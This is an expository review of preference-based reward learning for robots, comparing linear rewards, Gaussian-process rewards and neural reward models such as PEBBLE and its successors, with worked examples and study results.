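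The linear reward predicted people's answers as well as the Gaussian process with random questions did, but people rated its shots much lower. The test questions covered the whole range of shots, and a reward that only encodes "further left is better" predicts a fair number of those answers correctly. The rating depends on the single shot that the reward scores highest, which for the linear reward is always near a corner. People occasionally rated these shots highly, when their favourite target was near the edge. A reward can therefore predict answers reasonably well and still be a poor guide to what the robot should do, so studies that report only accuracy may understate the problem.

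The study is small, and its two features almost guarantee that a linear reward will fail on the central targets. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward could work with other features, such as the distance to each target, so the result doesn't show that golf is too complex for linear rewards. It does show that people notice when a linear reward fails because the features don't suit the task, and that 15 well-chosen answers were enough for a more flexible model to do better.

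Using distances as features has two drawbacks. Somebody has to tell the robot where the targets are, which wasn't necessary with the Gaussian process. The robot also has to learn eight weights instead of two. By the estimate in the previous section, learning the ratios of the eight weights to within a tenth takes at least 23 answers, compared with about three for speed and angle.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) repeat both the criticism and the concession in the journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, but now say only that linear rewards "often lack the required expressiveness".

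### What extra features cost

Defenders of linear rewards can reply that the engineer should simply add the missing term. A person whose ideal speed is 5 has a reward such as

−(v − 5)² = 10v − v² − 25

The constant doesn't affect comparisons, so this is a weighted sum of v and v², with weights 10 and −1. Speeds of 2, 5 and 8 score 16, 25 and 16. The engineer doesn't need to know the ideal speed in advance, because the ratio of the two weights determines it and the program learns that ratio from the answers.

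This is consistent with the proof about convex hulls, because adding a feature changes the hull. With v as the only feature, the possible speeds form a line with 5 in the middle. With v and v² as features, they form a parabola, and every point on a parabola is on the edge of its hull. Adding the product v × n also solves the problem with people nearby. With a weight of 1 on v and −2 on v × n, going fast adds 1 to the reward when nobody is near and subtracts 1 when somebody is.

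How the engineer computes the new term still matters. A robot that stands still half the time and moves at 10 for the other half has an average speed of 5. This jerky motion gets the top score of 25 if the program squares the average speed, but 0 if it squares the speed at each time step and then averages the squares.

Any reward over a finite set of trajectories, and so any ranking of them, can be written as a weighted sum of some list of features. The engineer can give each trajectory its own feature, which is 1 for that trajectory and 0 for all others, and use the trajectory's reward as the weight. But this list would be useless for learning, because the program would learn nothing about the other trajectories from an answer comparing two of them. The features have to be few enough for the program to generalise from a small number of answers.

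A more realistic approach is to start with d base features and add all their squares and products. This gives the d features themselves, d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products of two different features, for a total of d(d + 3)/2 terms. The table is based on the same rough estimate of a little over three perfect answers per unknown number.

| Base features | All terms up to degree two | Minimum answers, base features only | Minimum answers, all terms |
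|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 43 |
| 10 | 65 | 30 | 213 |
| 30 | 495 | 96 | 1,640 |

A patient person could manage the 14 terms, but hardly anyone would answer enough questions for 495.

The estimate is pessimistic if most of the terms don't matter. Suppose the program can assume that only 5 of the 65 terms have a nonzero weight. Identifying them takes about 23 bits, and learning the ratios of their weights about 13 more, so 36 perfect answers could be enough. An engineer could also remove unlikely terms beforehand, or ask a language model to do it, as Merker and colleagues did for irrelevant objects on the table. I think this is a strong reply for tasks with around ten base features, although removing a term that matters would bring back the original problem.

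Someone must still choose the base features. Squares and products of speed and distance to the laptop can't give the distance to the cat. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) consider it impossible to list in advance everything that users of a real robot might care about. For example, a factory worker may care how the robot rotates a part when handing it over, while the engineer only thought of the part's position. Gaussian processes have this problem too.

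### Confident in the wrong weights

A reward class is misspecified when no reward in it matches the person's preferences. The posterior usually narrows anyway, so its spread doesn't show that something is wrong. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) explains that the posterior then targets the parameters whose predictions are closest to the real data, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With more answers, the program becomes more confident in the weights that fit best, even though they are wrong.

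Suppose the program shows a person random pairs of speeds between 0 and 10, and the person always picks the one closer to their ideal speed of 6. The faster speed is closer to 6 whenever the average of the two is below 6, which is true of 68% of pairs. To keep the calculation simple, say the program considers only two possibilities, "faster is better" and "slower is better", and assumes that people's answers match the true one 68% of the time.

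After 25 questions, the person will have picked the faster speed about 17 times and the slower one about 8 times. The odds in favour of "faster is better" are then (0.68/0.32)⁹, or almost 900 to 1. After 100 questions they are about 600 billion to 1. The program treats the 32% of answers that favour the slower speed as mistakes, although the person made none. The robot will move at 10 metres per second, which this person likes no better than 2.

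Choosing questions actively doesn't correct this. The most revealing question would be whether the person prefers 6 or 10, because the person would pick 6 every time. But the program calculates information gain from its own predictions. It assigns almost all its probability to weights that favor higher speeds, so it predicts a 68% chance of the answer "10", and knowing the weights for certain would hardly change that prediction. Both terms of the formula are about 0.90 bits, so the expected gain is close to zero and gives no reason to select the question that would expose the error.

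Statisticians have described the same problem for experiments in general. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns that Bayesian design methods can be particularly sensitive to misspecification because they use the same model to interpret the data and to decide which data to collect. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) adds that they may favour experiments that look highly informative under the assumed model but turn out not to be. It proposes choosing experiments for the worst case among a limited range of departures from the model. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate score for experiments that would reveal a faulty model.

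The golf study showed a similar pattern. The linear method only tried shots near the edge of the possible range, so it was unlikely to learn that people liked shots in the middle.

An easy precaution is to set aside a few random questions as a test, as Bıyık and colleagues did. If the learned reward predicts only 62% of the answers correctly, either the person is careless or the features are inadequate. Asking some questions twice would help distinguish these cases, because careless people contradict themselves, while a person with a clear preference for 6 over 10 gives the same answer each time.

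### Noticing that a feature is missing

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for a robot to notice that none of its possible rewards explains what a person is doing. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and model a demonstration ξ as

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β θ·φ(ξ))

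where θ is a list of weights of length 1 and β measures how consistently the person follows them. Other methods usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights and treat it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain the person's behaviour. If β is low for every possible θ, the robot should suspect that a feature is missing. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

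In one study, 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the three features, confidence was correctly low for all weights.

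Two other tests exposed weaknesses. In one, the robot started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot then inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed if it is correlated with a listed one, at least until the robot sees cases where the correlation doesn't hold.

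The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. This feature was on the list, but the program summed the distance over the whole path, so the best path by that measure went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration often looked like a poor attempt. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right feature clearly.

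Bobu and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people pushed the arm to correct its movements. In half of the tasks, the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's reward function, such as the angle of the cup. A standard method, which assumes that its features can explain every push, would change its weight for distance to the table when somebody was only trying to straighten the cup. With the new method, the robot learned less from pushes that its features couldn't explain, and its final behaviour was significantly closer to what was intended than with the standard method. When the reward function included the relevant feature, the methods didn't differ significantly. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the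 method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it the missing feature.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when β falls below a threshold. To teach distance to the laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away several times in different directions. The robot learns a function from these movements and adds it to the list of features with a weight of zero. It then updates the weights using the correction that didn't fit its existing features. The reward can remain a weighted sum, and the person supplies the missing feature without writing code.

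*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which a feature is on the list but the demonstrations don't reflect it. Its model multiplies each feature's weight by the attention the person gives that feature, and the demonstrations depend only on the product. If the product is close to zero, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

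To find neglected features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations, as in *Asking Smarter Questions*, and compares this with the variation in simulated trajectories that either optimise the feature or ignore it. If the feature varies about as much as in the trajectories that ignore it, the robot names it and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. This method can't detect a feature that isn't on the list, because the robot has no values to compare.

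In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues compared how much effort it took to answer preference queries and to give these extra demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand of the queries at 3.8 on average, while a separate group had rated the demonstrations at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant. The query method also takes the list of possible features as given, and any mistake about which of them the person neglected carries over into the prior.

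A missing feature is harder to detect from comparisons than from demonstrations. A demonstration is one of a huge number of possible paths, so it can look like a poor choice under every set of weights. In a single comparison between A and B, some set of weights fits whichever answer the person gives, unless the two options have identical features. With d features, any d answers perfectly fit some set of weights, as long as no question's feature difference ψ is a linear combination of the others. Those weights are the solution to d independent equations with d unknowns, which set w · ψ to +1 wherever the person picked A and to −1 wherever they picked B.

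With speed as the only feature, the second answer was enough to reveal a contradiction. With four features, the first four answers may fit perfectly even if the person cares about something else entirely. Adding squares and products to 30 base features gives 495 features, so the first 495 answers may fit perfectly. Bobu and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method, the more rewards a robot can represent, the more human input it needs to discover that none of them is right.

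## The case for neural rewards trained with deep reinforcement learning

Because an engineer can only add a feature after thinking of it, supporters of neural reward models conclude that, for a complex task, the program should learn the reward from the robot's states and actions, or from images, without a list of features. Christiano and colleagues give two examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It isn't clear how to write a reward for either task in terms of the robot's sensors, but most people can tell whether the robot has done it well.

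Even when an engineer knows which features matter, they can be hard to measure. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions earlier projects that used accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring. Someone watching a video can judge both without special equipment.

### How the training loop works

Most of these methods follow the procedure that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. The program trains two neural networks. The reward network takes the state and action at one time step and outputs a number, the predicted reward. The policy network takes the state and chooses the robot's next action. Training repeats four steps:

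1. The robot acts according to its current policy, usually in simulation, and the program records what happens.
2. The program selects pairs of segments from the recordings and shows them to a person as short videos.
3. The program adjusts the reward network to fit all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy network to collect more predicted reward.

In the 2017 version, these steps run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising while the person answers.

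To predict an answer in step 3, the program adds up the predicted rewards over each segment and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. It then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network assigned high probability to the answers that people gave:

loss = −Σ [μ_A ln P(person picks A) + μ_B ln P(person picks B)]

The sum runs over all the questions. If the person picked A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0; if they picked B, the values are reversed. For a tie, both are 0.5. Christiano and colleagues also let people say they couldn't compare two segments, and discarded those questions.

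Suppose segment A has three time steps with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 1, and segment B has a total of 0. The network then gives A a 0.73 probability of being picked. The loss for this question is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and 1.31 if they pick B. Either way, the program raises the predicted rewards in the segment the person picked and lowers those in the other.

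The strength of this correction is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the answer, so it is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for the more surprising answer B. It is the same for all three time steps, because only their sum enters the formula. One answer is therefore not enough to identify which moment the person liked. The network has to learn this from many comparisons, in which good moments repeatedly appear in the preferred segments.

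The person has to keep answering questions as the policy improves, because the robot gets into situations that the earlier questions didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the start of training, the results were poor. They therefore asked a quarter of the questions about a randomly initialised policy and the rest during training, at a gradually falling rate.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that learning a reward separately from the policy lets an engineer test the reward network by itself and lets the robot train on experience that nobody has judged. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's experience.

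The answers alone can't determine all the parameters of even a small network. For the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used reward networks with two layers of 64 units. With 20 inputs, such a network has about 5,600 parameters, while 700 answers provide at most 700 bits. To prevent the network from memorising the answers, they held out about 37% of them and penalised large parameters. They adjusted this penalty to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

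### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and Atari games, with both human and simulated teachers. The table lists the experiments with human teachers.

| Task | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Contractors, or an author for two of the tasks |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors |
| Backflips with a one-legged robot | 900 | The authors |
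| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | The authors |
| Staying level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 | The authors |

On the eight robotics tasks, 700 answers nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes training more efficient. Depending on the task, answers from people were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. The exception was a four-legged robot, which learned better from people because they had been told to prefer clips where it stood upright.

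The games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the program matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on two of them, but on two others it never caught up. With human answers, it did not get past the first level of another game, Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

These experiments showed that deep reinforcement learning can work with answers from people, but they are weaker evidence that the robotics tasks needed a neural reward. The contractors' written instructions already named the important quantities. For the one-legged robot, they were to judge clips first by how far it moved to the right and then, if the clips were roughly tied, by its height. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the true rewards in these tasks were second-degree polynomials of the inputs, so a simpler reward model would have been enough.

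A polynomial wouldn't necessarily have needed fewer answers, though. Twenty inputs give 230 terms up to degree two, and by the rough estimate in the previous section, learning their weights would take at least 760 perfect answers. A linear method would have a clear advantage only if it could assume most of the terms don't matter.

The backflips are better evidence for neural rewards because the simulator had no reward for them, and writing one by hand would be difficult. But the authors gave the answers and judged the results themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for other people.

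Comparing numbers of answers can also exaggerate how much more human time neural rewards need. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per question, so 700 answers took about 35 to 60 minutes. In the DemPref study, one demonstration and 15 answers took about 30 minutes, partly because the program was slow to choose each question. Christiano and colleagues report collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that assumed linear rewards, but using less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short.

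### PEBBLE

The best-known successor is PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues designed to learn more from each answer. It makes two main changes to the 2017 procedure.

The first change concerns the start of training. An untrained robot moves at random, and it is hard for a person to say which of two clips of random twitching is better. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore before asking anything. During this phase, the robot receives a reward for reaching unusual states:

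exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states)

The robot gets a high score for reaching a state far from those it has already visited, so it tries a wide range of movements. After about 10,000 time steps, the program's queries can cover more varied behaviour.

PEBBLE's second change is to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the robot's latest behaviour and need a lot of new experience after each update. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, which stores all the robot's experience and trains on it repeatedly.

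The rewards saved with stored experience go out of date as the reward network changes. Suppose the arm moves close to a door handle early in training and the reward network gives this step a score of 0.1. After a hundred more answers, the network would give the same step 0.7, but the memory still contains the old score. PEBBLE solves this by relabelling, which means recomputing the reward for every stored step each time the reward network changes. This requires no further practice or answers. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance considerably, and adding the exploration phase improved it further.

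On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated answers performed as well as the same algorithm trained with the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward benchmark, even though Lee and colleagues gave it up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched the true reward on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, but it needed many more answers. The budgets were 2,500 to 10,000 answers for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 to 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole.

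Hejna and Sadigh base much of their criticism on these numbers. By their count, learning to open a drawer takes 25,000 answers, and some Meta-World tasks take up to 50,000. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, a person would need 21 to 35 hours for the drawer task alone. When they cut PEBBLE's budgets to a twentieth of the maximum, it could no longer learn a useful policy.

Manipulation tasks need particularly many answers from people because many of them have stages. A person can't say much about where a block should go until the robot has learned to grasp it, so the network learns little about the later stages from answers given early in training.

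Lee and colleagues needed far fewer answers when they were the teachers themselves. They taught a simulated cart to swing a pole and a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers each, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The backflip had taken 900 answers in 2017. These counts are close to those in the linear studies, and nobody had to define a feature for a backflip or a wave. But Lee and colleagues knew how their program worked, and they showed success with videos rather than measurements.

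PEBBLE did less well in Hejna and Sadigh's tests with human users. It failed to learn to close a window but made some progress on closing a door, which the robot can do by slamming its arm into the door. The amount of human feedback PEBBLE needs therefore seems to be a problem for manipulation, but not every task with a neural reward needs that much.

### What a neural reward leaves out

A neural reward can only respond to what is in its inputs, even though supporters say it makes no assumptions about the structure of the reward. In most Meta-World experiments, the inputs are coordinates, including the positions of the relevant objects. Somebody chose these coordinates, much as an engineer chooses features, and a network that doesn't receive the position of a cat can't learn to avoid it. Camera images reduce this problem, but they still leave out some information, such as whether a pan is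 hot.

People can also judge only what they see in the clips. The simulated robotics tasks originally penalised large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torques aren't visible on video. This limit applies to linear rewards too, because no reward model can learn about something that never affects people's answers.

The network's design also restricts the reward. PEBBLE limits the predicted reward at each time step to between −1 and 1. If two segments differ at only one step, their total rewards can differ by at most 2, so no network in PEBBLE can give either segment more than a 0.88 probability of being chosen, even if the robot hits somebody at that step in one segment and every person would choose the other.

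The most important restriction is that the reward usually depends only on the current state and action. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) point out that the network scores each step independently and the program then adds up the scores. If a person wants a robot to wipe a table exactly twice, a third wipe that looks the same as the first gets the same reward, unless the state includes a count of the wipes.

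Linear rewards can be more expressive in this respect, because their features can describe a whole trajectory. In Bıyık and Sadigh's hill-climbing task, for example, one feature was the furthest point the car reached. A sum of rewards for single states can't express this in general, because a car that reached the same point twice would collect the reward twice. Christiano and colleagues mention that a recurrent network could solve this by taking the whole sequence of observations into account. For the Atari games, they used the last four frames as input, which show how things are moving but not what happened a minute earlier.

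### What the program can no longer calculate

With a neural reward, the posterior is no longer log-concave. If a network fits the answers well, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes its parameters but not the reward it computes. If the posterior were log-concave, the point halfway between the two sets of parameters would be at least as probable as they are. But at that point the two units are identical, and the network generally computes a different and worse reward. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to order the 64 units in a layer, so the posterior has an enormous number of equally good peaks.

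With neural rewards, the fast sampling methods for linear rewards lose their guarantees. Christiano and colleagues instead train three reward networks and use their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. PEBBLE also trains three, but by default it queries the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to 0.5. The guarantee for volume removal doesn't hold in practice either, because it requires estimating how much probability each answer would remove, and three networks are too few to estimate this accurately.

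A neural reward also has no readable weights, so the engineer can't check or correct it by hand. Each reward network in PEBBLE has three layers of 256 units, which makes about 140,000 parameters when there are 40 inputs. To find out what the network rewards, the engineer has to test it on examples.

### Fewer answers since PEBBLE

Most later methods keep PEBBLE's basic procedure but try to need fewer answers from the person. Metcalf and colleagues train part of the reward network to predict what happens next, using all the robot's stored experience. This training requires no answers, so the network can learn useful features of the task before it learns which of them the person cares about. The final reward is a weighted sum of these learned features, so the method is still similar in part to linear ones.

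They measured performance as a share of what a robot achieves with the true reward, averaged over training. On three locomotion tasks, one version of their method scored 0.63 to 0.66 with 50 simulated answers. PEBBLE scored 0.21 to 0.38 with 50 answers and 0.56 to 0.86 with 500. The same version of their method did very poorly on both manipulation tasks. On the harder one, sweeping an object into a hole, the best of six methods scored only 0.25 with 2,500 answers and 0.48 with 10,000.

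*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared several successors on six Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher. The paper's own method queries the teacher about segments with clear movement in different directions, and encourages the robot to visit rarely reached states that resemble preferred behaviour. The table shows average success rates after a million time steps.

| Method | Main change | Success rate |
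|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | | 53% |
| QPA | Asks about the robot's recent behaviour | 53% |
| MRN | Also adjusts the reward network according to how well the policy's value estimates fit the answers | 54% |
| RUNE | Rewards the robot for exploring where the reward networks disagree | 60% |
| SENIOR, built on MRN | Clearer questions and guided exploration | 97% |

Their tests on two of these tasks included budgets of 150, 250 and 500 answers, far below the thousands in the PEBBLE experiments. They also tested the method on four tasks with a physical robot. The results suggest that neural rewards don't inherently need tens of thousands of answers, and that a good part of the original need came from unhelpful questions and poor exploration. However, the teacher never made mistakes, and it answered according to a hand-written reward.

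Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, combine a neural reward with a rough reward that is available before training:

reward(s, a) = prior reward(s, a) + learned correction(s, a)

The prior reward can be a weighted sum of features. For moving an object, it might be the negative distance from the gripper to the object, plus the negative distance from the object to its goal. The network then learns a correction to this reward from the person's answers. On two Meta-World tasks, robots trained on the prior rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while robots trained on the corrected rewards reached 100%.

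The combination also needed fewer answers. These experiments normally used 5,000 simulated answers over 500,000 time steps. When Cao and colleagues reduced the number of answers to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the method with a hand-written prior stayed at 85% or higher. The method succeeded even when the prior had the wrong sign, because the network also received the prior's value as an input and could learn to reverse it. This is good evidence for a compromise in which the engineer writes down the obvious features and the network learns the rest.

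They also tested the effect of mistakes. When 10% of the simulated answers were wrong, MRN succeeded at pressing a button only 16% of the time, compared with 99% for the combined method with a hand-written prior. With 15% wrong, the rates were 2% and 46%. People often make mistakes at this rate, so tests with perfect simulated teachers may greatly overstate how efficient the neural methods would be in use. According to the overview in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), *RIME* addresses this problem by filtering out suspicious answers.

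Cao and colleagues tested the combined method with only five volunteers, who provided 400 answers on a window-opening task. The method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which struggled. But the interface displayed each segment's total reward above the video as a reference, so the volunteers had more information than the robot's behaviour alone.

On a physical robot arm, the combined method succeeded in 95% of attempts at picking up a block and moving it to a goal, while PEBBLE never succeeded. Both policies had trained in simulation for 800,000 time steps, with a program answering about 8,000 preference questions. The experiment shows that the behaviour transfers to a real arm, but it did not test whether a person could teach it.

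Research in 2026 still relies heavily on simulated tasks. *UBP2* (2026), which plans with a learned model of the environment, uses Meta-World and the usual numbers of answers. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the person with a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. In its pairwise experiments, the model compares two still frames, and the program fits the reward with the same Bradley-Terry loss. This makes it practical to collect thousands of answers, but the robot then learns the model's judgement of the task instead of a particular person's preferences. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses people and a real robot arm on three manipulation tasks. It treats a person's interventions during training as signs of preference, so the person corrects the robot as it works instead of comparing videos.

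### Learning the policy without a reward

Some methods skip the reward network and train the policy directly on the answers. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, argue that people judge a segment by how close its actions are to the best ones available, rather than by how much reward it contains. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, two segments that stop short of it have the same total, but most people would prefer the one that moves towards it. In a common form of reinforcement learning that favours varied behaviour, the advantage of an action, meaning how good it is compared with the policy's usual behaviour, equals α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the best policy chooses action a in state s and α is a constant. The method therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with this quantity and adjusts the policy until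 it predicts the answers. On Meta-World tasks with images as input, it matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times faster. With more comparisons per segment, it did better on five of six tasks. With limited data, however, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. *PAWS* (2026) compared methods of this kind and found that, with only 50 answers, several did worse than imitating the recorded behaviour. It also collected answers from ten people other than its authors, who each made 50 comparisons for pressing a button and 50 for opening a door.

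## Kernel rewards and learned features

Neural reward models replace both the engineer's list of features and the weighted sum, but several other methods replace only one. Some keep the engineer's features and let the reward be any smooth function of them. Others keep the weighted sum and get the features from data, people or a language model.

### Rewards with a kernel

The Gaussian process method that did well in the mini-golf study belongs to the first group. Bıyık and colleagues write the reward as

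R(ξ) = f(Ψ(ξ))

where Ψ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a trajectory and f is an unknown function. A linear reward is the special case in which f is a weighted sum. The program assumes no formula for f. It only assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and it measures similarity with a function called a kernel:

k(a, b) = e^(−θ‖a − b‖²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two lists of feature values, and θ sets how quickly the similarity falls off. For the household robot from earlier, with speed as its only feature and θ = 0.1, speeds 1 metre per second apart have a similarity of 0.90, speeds 3 apart have 0.41, and speeds 6 apart have 0.03. Before the first answer, the program treats the rewards at any set of speeds as jointly normal, with these similarities as their covariances. Evidence about a speed of 5 therefore strongly affects the estimate for 6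 but has very little effect on the estimate for 10.

Bıyık and colleagues fix f at zero for one arbitrary point c, the anchor, by subtracting a second term from the kernel, e^(−θ‖a − c‖² − θ‖b − c‖²). When a is the anchor, the two terms are equal and cancel, so the reward there has no uncertainty.

After an answer, the program multiplies this normal distribution by the probit formula for the answer. The product is no longer normal and has no convenient formula, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. They also mention expectation propagation, which is more accurate but slower.

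Suppose the person wants a speed of 5 and picks 5 over 2 and 5 over 8. In the linear model, the weight that best explained these answers was zero. With the anchor at 5 and √2σ set to 1, the Gaussian process gives these estimates:

| Speed (m/s) | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.39 | −0.34 |

Two answers are enough to put the peak in the right place, but its height is still very uncertain. The standard deviation of the reward at 2 metres per second only falls from 0.91 to 0.76. The estimates rise again towards 0 and 10 because a Gaussian process doesn't continue a trend beyond the data. Fitting a weighted sum of speed and its square to the same answers would have put the rewards at 0 and 10 below those at 2 and 8.

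The posterior still has a single peak because the logarithm of the probit formula is a concave function of the rewards. A Gaussian process with this kernel is equivalent to a weighted sum of infinitely many fixed features, so it is linear in its weights, which is the statisticians' sense of the word. That linearity keeps inference easy, even though the reward is no longer linear in the engineer's features.

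Choosing questions is harder with a Gaussian process than with a linear reward, because a sampled function needs a separate value for each trajectory, while one sampled weight vector scores them all. Bıyık and colleagues avoid this sampling with a formula that computes information gain from only the mean and variance of the difference between two rewards. In the example, asking about 2 and 8 would give about 0.32 bits, while repeating the question about 5 and 2 would give about 0.18. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that comparing a trajectory with itself scores zero, so this method avoids the flaw in volume removal.

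### The Gaussian process in simulation

Bıyık and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with a linear reward on the driving task, which had four features, and the ball-tossing task, which had two. A simulated teacher answered up to 200 questions according to either a linear or a quadratic reward with random weights. The program then predicted the teacher's answers to new questions.

When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. When the reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely between runs, depending on how well a linear function fit the quadratic reward. Each condition had only five runs.

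The true reward in this comparison was quadratic, so a linear method could have represented it exactly if its features had included the squares and products of the original ones. This would have meant 14 features in place of four, or five in place of two. Bıyık and colleagues showed that a Gaussian process beats a linear reward on the original features, but they didn't test it against a linear reward that included the extra ones.

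The journal version adds a swimming robot with ten features. Bıyık and colleagues computed these by averaging the robot's joint angles, velocities and torques over time, rather than designing them by hand. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 answers, though it was improving. They attribute the gap to the number of features. If three well-spaced values cover the range of one feature, covering every combination takes 9 points for two features and 59,049 for ten. Learning a smooth function takes fewer points than that in practice, but a linear model has only ten weights to learn.

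The program also needs a lot of computation. It took over 80 seconds on average to choose each question from 1,000 recorded trajectories, so 200 questions would take more than four hours. Its matrices grow with the number of answers, and Bıyık and colleagues say that using more than 200 answers would take too much computation.

Part of this effort is unnecessary if the robot only has to find the best trajectory. The question about 2 and 8 metres per second is informative, but both speeds are probably worse than 5, so the answer will hardly affect the robot's choice of speed. The journal version therefore includes a variant that always compares the current best guess with one other trajectory and needs 0.12 seconds per question. In the swimming task, this variant found better trajectories than the full method throughout the 200 questions. In the driving task, it was ahead at first but fell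 behind later, probably because it neglected regions that it had wrongly estimated to be poor.

A person using this method still has to supply a short list of features and answer the preference questions. The engineer no longer has to tune the shape of each feature, such as how steeply a penalty rises near the edge of the road. But Bıyık and colleagues consider using the whole trajectory as input unrealistic in most cases, and they leave learning the features for future work.

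### Adding a learned feature

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, keep the weighted sum and let a neural network supply one of its terms. For driving, the reward is

r = w₁ × lane + w₂ × speed + w₃ × heading + w₄ × collision avoidance + w₅ × learned feature

The first four features are hand-written formulas. The fifth is the output of a small network that receives the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance to the other car. The network is trained on the same answers as the weights. Further learned features turned out to be redundant.

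Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen for them and 75 standard test questions. Of the first 100 answers, 70 were used to train the network and 30 to pick the best of 40 training runs. The network has about 600 parameters, which made overfitting a serious risk, but the learned feature still improved accuracy on the test questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. This is good evidence that the hand-written list of features left out something most of these drivers cared about.

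The learned feature also made the best trajectories differ more between drivers. With only the hand-written features, they were almost identical for everyone except one driver, who had often chosen to go backwards. However, Katz and colleagues did not ask the drivers whether they preferred the new trajectories.

Prediction accuracy failed to improve only for the driver whose answers the hand-written features had already predicted best. That driver's trajectory was also the only unsafe one with the learned feature. Adding a flexible term can therefore do harm when the simple reward already fits well, so an engineer should compare the rewards with and without the learned feature on held-out answers before using it.

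An engineer can also inspect a single learned feature by plotting it. For one driver, the feature was highest when the car drove straight ahead in the lane to the left of the other car, and it was lower near the other car and outside the lanes. Its value did not depend on whether the car was in front or behind, because the network received only the distance between the two cars. After Katz and colleagues added the cars' relative position and speed as an input, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front.

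Katz and colleagues showed people trajectories that were each optimal for some plausible set of weights, rather than choosing questions by information gain. In one question chosen by information gain, the car either crashed repeatedly or left the road and drove backwards. Such a question is informative about the weights but reveals little about anyone's driving style. The weights behind the trajectories they showed covered only the hand-written features, and they trained the network only after collecting all the answers, so none of the questions was aimed at finding out what those features had left out.

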